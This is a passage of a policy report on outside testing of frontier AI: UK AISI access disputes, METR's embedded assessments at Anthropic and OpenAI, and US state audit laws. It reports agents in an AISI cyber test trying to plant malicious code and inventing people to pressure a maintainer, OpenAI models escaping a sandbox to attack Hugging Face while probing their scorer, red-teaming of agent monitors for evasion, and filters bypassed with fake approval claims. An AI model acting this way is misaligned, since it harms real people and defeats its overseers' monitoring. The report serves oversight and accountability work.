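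OpenAI and Anthropic gave fuller accounts of their work with the two government institutes in September 2025. OpenAI had let AISI see prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without safeguards, and the written reasoning of its safety monitor. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about protections against biological misuse. In response, OpenAI changed its software, enforced its policies differently and retrained some of its filters. Anthropic had supplied several versions of the filters that guard its Claude models. The testers got past them with false claims that a human had already approved a request, and with requests disguised in code. One attack worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

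These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies have an interest in looking cooperative. But the details are specific enough to be persuasive, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment testing. Neither company described cancelling or postponing a release because of what AISI found. The public evidence shows that testing improves safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence that testing ever changes a decision to release.

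### Developers that held models back

AISI can test only the models it receives. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet given it access to models before release, though Google DeepMind had allowed some. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. The institute had announced in February that pre-deployment testing was under way, but it did not name any models or describe how much access its testers had, so the announcement and Politico's report can both be right. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each submitted a model for the joint reports.

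The next dispute concerned Google. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card, a short document on the model's design and safety tests, weeks later. Google said the first version was an experimental release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside experts had tested the model. It also confirmed that it had given the model to AISI only after the release.

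Whether Google broke a promise depends on whether it is judged against the Seoul text or the Bletchley agreement. Under the Seoul text, companies should explain how outsiders such as governments take part in their risk assessments, "if at all". A late and thin model card is hard to reconcile with this, but a company could comply without giving any government early access. The Bletchley agreement concerned testing before release, so a test that starts afterwards clearly falls short of it. Neither document named anyone to settle such a dispute, and the parliamentarians could do little except write a letter.

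According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had launched a model without doing so. In the spring, the institute had been the only government body outside the United States to receive the original Mythos for safety testing. The new model was meant for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, adds that the model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners. Early testing is most useful for models with these features.

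Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released its competing model, Astra, and AISI tested it that same week, Jones reports. For a time, AISI could therefore examine OpenAI's most capable cyber model but not Anthropic's.

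### The American request and its reversal

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, which suggested that the decision had not been Anthropic's alone. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the models at issue were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before the Politico report.

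A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers. The first was that the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, places this in the context of a series of recent incidents and growing concern about cyber risk. The official's second reason was "Because they're American companies", and the official added that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

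The practical reason has some merit, because a model good at finding software flaws endangers everyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional group of testers is another place it could leak from. But AISI is a government laboratory that had already handled earlier Mythos models, so it is an odd place to start limiting access to models that their makers were launching anyway. The claim that the policy had always applied is also hard to assess. AISI tested Astra the week it was released, which fits the policy only if the Americans had finished with it first.

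The request did fit a pattern, though. In July the US government had begun approving the lists of partners that get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to CNBC's sources, as cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary. Under this pattern, a foreign testing institute would be one more partner on a list that Washington controls.

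The administration dropped the request in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters, whose account the newspaper printed, gives no official reason for the change but treats it as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work. It also notes that the president's AI task force had just told developers to report security incidents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports, but it was 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

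AISI lost less than those figures suggest because its own most dangerous cyber tests were on hold during September. It could not have run them on the new models even if the developers had delivered every model on time.

### The August 2026 incident

On 4 August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an old cyber range with a new one. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI had given the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which it could do as a "trusted testing partner". The aim was to measure what a capable attacker could achieve with the models.

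In ten attempts, an agent went beyond the task and onto the live internet. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to strangers. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

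The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving one of the test machines. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The sandboxes allowed internet access by design, so no agent had broken out.

Almost all of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The numbers invite a comparison between rivals:

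| Model | Attempts | Attempts with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused its accounts, so the attempts were not independent. AISI also set up the task wrongly in a number of attempts, which led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. Mythos 5 may well be more inclined to this behaviour than its competitor, but an exercise with these faults cannot show by how much.

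Responsibility is just as hard to divide. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that it was too slow to revise its view of the risks of internet access as models improved. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the technical report, notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Yet some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistakes in the set-up do not fully explain the behaviour. It is also unclear when, or whether, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

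Both parties have a stake in whether the incident is blamed on AISI's set-up or Anthropic's model. On 23 October both published investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count, nine of 43 attempts, and stresses that safeguards carried by its generally released models had been disabled for the test. AISI had announced in August that METR, a non-profit evaluator, would carry out an independent review, whose scope the two were still working out. Independent review matters more than usual here because AISI, which normally investigates developers' models, was investigating itself.

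Other testers had the same problem. OpenAI had reported an incident of its own, and Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected developers of staging such incidents to advertise their products' power. That theory fits the British case badly, because a government institute detected the behaviour and made it public despite some damage to its own reputation.

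The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, since repeating them under the same conditions could have let other agents loose on the public. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after three changes that AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes:

- **Internet access.** Staff now have to justify it for each evaluation, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach. It was previously standard in cyber tests.
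- **Monitoring.** New systems watch an evaluation while it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- **Test design.** Evaluators assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the task has a solution by the intended route.

The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, helped with the work, which AISI describes as a first phase. The reforms may make an agent look less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands, because a real attacker can use the whole internet and an agent under tight controls cannot. Simulation partly solves this problem. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did, and this time the targets were simulated.

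### Whether the law should require access

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but AISI still has no right to see a model. A private member's bill due before Parliament in September 2026 would instead prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors.

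The main argument for a statutory right is fairness between competitors. At present, Alder can submit its model, wait for the results and then have to answer for whatever AISI finds, while Birch skips the test and releases first. Requiring both to submit would remove the advantage of skipping the test. It would also protect the institute's independence, since developers could no longer stop submitting models after a harsh report.

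A law would also change what developers give AISI. Much of the institute's best work has relied on things that are hard to define in a statute, such as prototypes of safeguards, a monitor's private reasoning, and engineers who answer questions. A company under compulsion might hand over only the model. AISI does not ask for such powers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wants to help the industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards. Part of that may be diplomacy, since AISI depends on developers' goodwill and has little to gain from threatening them.

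The August incident gives developers another reason to object, since a company that must hand over a model with its filters switched off can reasonably ask how well the recipient can contain it. The reforms partly address this concern, but they are only a few months old.

A British law requiring access would probably have helped in only one of the two disputes. Google chose for itself when to hand over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a law could have made it do so earlier, at least as a condition of selling the model in Britain. In September 2026, the obstacle was the White House. A British law would have left Anthropic and OpenAI facing conflicting demands from two governments, and the US government had already cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. The companies would probably have obeyed Washington and released their models late in Britain, or not at all.

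Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on early access. They propose that it support British companies that test AI and do research that doesn't require unreleased models, such as finding ways to trace what AI agents do. This would keep the institute useful during the next interruption, but it would not show what an untested model can do. Parliament could also require any developer that sells a frontier model in Britain to state whether it offered the model to AISI, how long before release, and with which safeguards removed. This requirement would be narrower than a right of access. It would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 any sooner, but the public would have learned of the gap from the company on launch day.

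## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, has no government authority to draw on when a company refuses a request. But in 2026 it gained deeper access to two competing developers than any government tester is publicly known to have had. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its own list of partners. It also works with AISI, and agreed to review that institute's August incident. Much of the industry and one of the government institutes therefore work with the same small organisation.

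### Money, secrets and approval

METR is funded by donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations. METR (2025) told prospective donors in November 2025 that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in the following year. The developers give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text in which they bill customers. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Losing one company's tokens would inconvenience METR, but losing its cooperation would be much worse, because METR cannot assess a company's internal systems from outside.

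To keep its clients' secrets separate, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed inside the organisation. The most restricted information is what an unreleased model can do, when METR will test it, and even which developer made it. Only the researchers directly involved know this, and they use codenames to discuss it. If Alder and Birch both sent METR a model, most of its staff would not know whose models they were. The rules mainly guard against careless talk and leaks from computer systems.

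A tester with several clients is also a tempting target for outsiders. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had mistakenly left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. It still regarded both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

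Developers usually read METR's reports before publication, but their control over the text varies. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. The developers had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside a company might start operating without its knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information for it, and METR could publish without their approval. All four answered the same detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and how they monitor it. A shared tester is most useful for questions like these, which no developer would have answered for a competitor. METR could report, for example, that the companies differ in how thoroughly they track their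 internal use of computing power.

### What short tests and written evidence can support

METR's evaluations in 2025 show why it wanted more access. It tested OpenAI's o3 that April in a relatively short time and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Such a test gives a lower bound on what the model can do. It may be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but it is weak evidence that a model is safe, which is usually what the developer wants to show.

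Later that year METR tried checking a developer's argument instead. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would not see. But METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and it conceded that its procedure would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

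The procedure became more demanding in 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's case, the claim that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

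METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model automating any of them. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Because Anthropic planned to revise its report, METR published both its original review, written before the revision, and an updated one, and recommended the original to readers.

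### The first assessments inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, outsiders can question the developer's engineers and try the systems themselves, whereas a document review depends on what the developer wrote down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts two early examples, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI that summer. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, took part in the OpenAI assessment and in a separate exercise there that overlapped with it.

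| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI incident, July and August 2026 | OpenAI monitoring, 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One METR researcher | METR and Redwood Research | One researcher from each |
| Length | Three weeks | Six days on site | Three weeks |
| Subject | Some of the systems that monitor and restrict internal AI agents | How OpenAI's models behaved during the attack on Hugging Face | How much agent activity OpenAI monitored, and whether agents could disable the monitoring |
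| Main limit | One person, and only part of the systems | No use of the model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data | Excluded changes that OpenAI was already making |

At Anthropic, David Rein of METR attacked the monitoring to see whether a misbehaving agent could avoid detection. According to METR (2026), he found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on sabotage. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR described the exercise. METR considered one flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester working through a private interface would probably have missed it. METR's account does not mention any check of how Anthropic's staff respond to the monitor's alerts.

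The assessment at OpenAI followed an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later wrote that it had temporarily slowed model development and incurred "great cost and delays" to its research. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices investigating the models' behaviour. They spent six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits to let them settle open questions and address weaknesses in earlier drafts. They asked how OpenAI had put its datasets together and requested a fuller set of transcripts than it had first supplied.

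The investigators concluded that one of the main motivations of the models was to find out how the program that scored them worked. But they could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More time would have helped with the volume, but only OpenAI could have given them access to the model. The company under investigation therefore decided how thoroughly two outside organisations could examine the incident.

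*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the other exercise. Rein and Kaufman could read OpenAI's internal code, documentation and its monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and METR published an account in October. OpenAI has since told METR that it fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). A team that leaves after three weeks often cannot check the repairs, which is one of the best arguments for keeping outside evaluators there permanently.

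David Rein was METR's researcher on this exercise too. Within about four months, he studied weaknesses in the systems that two rival companies use to monitor their AI agents. What he learned in March probably made him better at the job in July, and there is no sign that he passed anything on. Still, codenames and restricted files could not have stopped him from using what he knew from the first assignment in the second. Neither company objected to this in public.

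### The commitments of September 2026

Until September, each of these visits was at the company's discretion, with no commitment to host another. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to growing public and political pressure. Illinois had already passed a law requiring annual outside audits from 2028.

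Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Akinai (2026), in Japan's *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, reports that the team has six members, with company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Akinai adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Six people are a large improvement on one researcher for three weeks, but they are still few for a company whose models, staff and internal tools constantly change. METR also cannot easily spare another six for each competitor.

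Anthropic also named two evaluators, SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Accenture arrangement as a partnership to create a full-service evaluation practice. A large consultancy could supply the staff that METR lacks, and it has long experience of keeping competing clients' affairs separate. But Accenture also works with Anthropic commercially, helping businesses adopt its Claude models. Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. A firm of Accenture's size can easily meet those criteria and still have a good business reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

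Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so it has an interest in better safety. But it also hosts models that compete with Claude, so letting it work inside Anthropic would directly raise the problem of keeping secrets between rivals.

Gyges rejects the plan altogether. He argues that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails on authority, because a bank cannot remove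 its supervisors.

The social ties are harder to assess. METR does not seem to favour friends in its reviews. It has told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, that its survey was poor and that it had miscounted an answer. However, METR agreed in each of its reviews from May, October and November 2026 that the risk was low. That may have been true, but outsiders often can't see the evidence they would need to judge for themselves.

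### What redaction takes from the reader

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. They had begun before the embedded arrangement, under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led only to small changes.

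Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how it had trained the models to behave. Each new model is more capable, so a finding based on the models' limits may soon no longer hold. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

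The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could learn from METR's review that the report made the monitoring look too good, but they could not judge whether the examples were serious or METR had overreacted. Engineers at rival companies could not check whether their own monitoring had the same weakness. Anthropic had left METR's text alone, but that did not help here because the evidence was missing from Anthropic's public report.

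The redactions two weeks later were much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

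These redactions matter more to the reader than usual, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same facts. METR disagreed with Anthropic on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

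Anthropic's reason is fair. Details of how a company has sped up its research are very valuable to competitors, and publishing them could make the race faster. But that makes this kind of evidence hard to publish under almost any contract. The terms had improved, since METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on what was removed. Deeper access also let METR see more, but much of what it saw was too valuable to competitors to publish.

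Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, for three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public reports, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who gain much less from fast progress, cannot contribute to safety standards without the facts. Nobody can tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one if both publish only a verdict.

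Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time will be obstacles. The report on the Hugging Face incident, which she considers fairly transparent, described the investigators' methods but left out their code and the prompts they gave to AI agents. Her first reason also raises a problem, because a report detailed enough for a competitor to copy a safety method may help that competitor in other ways. How well a monitor works can probably be published once the developer has fixed the faults, but the same is not true of how a company speeds up its research.

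### Contract terms for an evaluator with several clients

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. It also sets out terms for contracts between evaluators and developers. Some of these terms work less well when an evaluator has contracts with competing developers, which will often happen because so few organisations can do this work.

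Evaluators would get the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. They could also ask for more, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing. An evaluator working at one company would therefore pose about the same risk to its secrets as an employee. An evaluator with this access at two competing companies would know confidential information about both, which no employee of either does. Company laptops, activity logs and checks on notes that leave the building reduce the risk. Giving evaluators the same access as employees also doesn't guarantee that they see as much at one company as at another. If one company tells its own risk team less than the other does, the evaluator will see less there, and that company may look safer as a result.

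**Redaction.** Amodei proposed that a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. The November assessment shows how much "commercially sensitive" can cover when competitors are among the readers. The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had happened. If Alder used that clause and Birch did not, the public would learn about Birch's faults but not Alder's.

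**Conflicts of interest.** The paper takes its minimum terms for independence from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. They include disclosing conflicts and refusing any reward that depends on the result. These terms address an evaluator who is too close to the company she is assessing. An evaluator with several clients may instead be too close to that company's competitor. If she is assessing Birch, then Birch should also know about her friends and former colleagues at Alder. Disclosing those ties could conflict with METR's confidentiality policy, which covers its relationships with developers.

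Rotating evaluators between reviews protects their independence, but it can make the confidentiality problem worse, because an evaluator who leaves Alder's offices may be assigned to Birch next. If the organisation can spare her, she could spend the time between assignments on research that involves no developer. For small teams, the paper suggests having colleagues who are not embedded review the findings periodically instead. This avoids moving anyone, but the reviewers must learn some of the secrets too.

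A cooling-off period would require an evaluator to wait before taking a job with a developer she had assessed or with one of its competitors. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States face a similar one-year restriction. If the rule were strong enough, she might pose less risk to Alder's secrets than Alder's own engineers, who may be free to join Birch directly. But the rule applies only to a change of employer, so it would not have covered David Rein, who went from Anthropic's systems to OpenAI's without changing jobs. Requiring a similar gap between assignments would cover such moves, but it would also keep some of the few experienced people away from the work for months.

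A senior employee responsible for safety would answer for the developer's response to the findings. Serious or unresolved problems would escalate to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, the worst cases would go to a government body if everything else had failed. This process works when a problem affects only one company. But suppose an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw at one developer, Alder, and suspects that a competitor, Birch, has the same flaw. Alder's board has little reason to warn Birch, and the evaluator's confidentiality agreement probably forbids her to do so. A contract could let her report such a flaw immediately to a government testing centre, which could then warn Birch without naming Alder.

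## State laws on independent verifiers, and who pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their outside evaluators and can still dismiss them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. California and Connecticut have instead created a role for independent verification organisations, which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems, but neither state requires developers to hire one.

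The three enacted texts are the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, California's SB 813, which the tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). They compare as follows:

| | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813) | Connecticut (pilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
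| Must developers take part? | Yes, if large | No | No |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer; the state keeps no list | The developer, who may pick a designated body | The developer, from at most five approved bodies |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer may, at market rates | Not specified |
| What counts as independent? | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; the fee cannot depend on the result | The developer does not manage or control the verifier; the fee cannot depend on the result | Each verifier proposes its own policy on conflicts |
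| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | No duty to publish findings; verifiers report their methods to the state | Verifiers report to the state; developers must take part transparently |
| What does a bad finding trigger? | No penalty of its own | Nothing automatic | Corrective action, or loss of verification |

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These include Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Each covered company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.

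The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework and publishes what the law requires, but does not have to judge whether the framework is any good. Suppose one company, Alder, promises little and keeps its word, while its rival, Birch, promises a great deal and misses one commitment. Alder gets the better report, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less.

Auditors may see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. The Illinois Act does not stop the same firm from auditing two competitors, though the firm's report must list the staff involved and their conflicts of interest. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but it is uncertain whether the term would disqualify Accenture, which Anthropic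 has named as an evaluator and which helps businesses adopt Claude.

Before publication, the developer may remove trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety. It must keep the original and describe what kind of material it removed and why. Even the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted report. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

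A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a critical audit gives the attorney general a starting point for an investigation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the law begins to apply, a company will probably worry more about its customers reading the report than about the penalty.

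### Voluntary verification in California and Connecticut

California's bill originally would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 instead makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit, but not conclusive. This change prevents a lenient certificate from leaving victims without a claim, but it also removes most of developers' reason to seek certification. The state has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers.

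Connecticut's pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. In a press release from Fathom, the main group promoting such verifiers, Johns Hopkins University professor Gillian Hadfield describes the approach as one in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed experts verify them. But the enacted text gives verifiers a larger role by having each applicant propose its own acceptable level of risk, metrics and targets. The state's consumer protection department then decides whether to approve the applicant. A developer could choose, from five verifiers, the one whose definition of acceptable risk its model meets most easily.

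A verified developer can use the verification as evidence when a private party sues it over injury or property damage, if the verification covered that risk. It loses this advantage if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction, and it cannot use the evidence in enforcement actions by the state. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins.

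### The European rule and the federal bill

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for outside testing of the most capable models in addition to the developer's own. Developers that sign the code appoint the evaluators themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Few evaluators are available, so developers could use this second exception often.

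The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also called the FRONTIER AI Act, would add a judgement that Illinois leaves out, on whether a developer's framework is adequate. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, an auditor would certify that each large developer follows its own framework, and for very large developers a licensed verification organisation would also assess whether the framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues add that these assessments would happen every six months. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

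The bill is still at an early stage. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced only. It develops part of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have made the federal testing centre, then called CAISI, the main licensing body. If Congress passed the new bill, Illinois could accept compliance with the federal rules in place of its own, provided the federal audits were at least substantially equivalent.

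### Why payment matters without corruption

Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, which prevents the most obvious way of buying a favorable report, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Suppose five honest auditors look at the same ambiguous evidence about Alder, and two would pass the company while three would not. Alder talks to all five and hires one of the two. Nobody has lied, but the public sees the pass and never learns that three auditors disagreed. If other developers choose the same way, stricter auditors get less work and may eventually close.

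Repeat business adds to the pressure on auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

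Credit ratings also show how much damage this can do. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank whose securities did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and the securities collapsed in value along with the housing market.

### The Gujarat experiment

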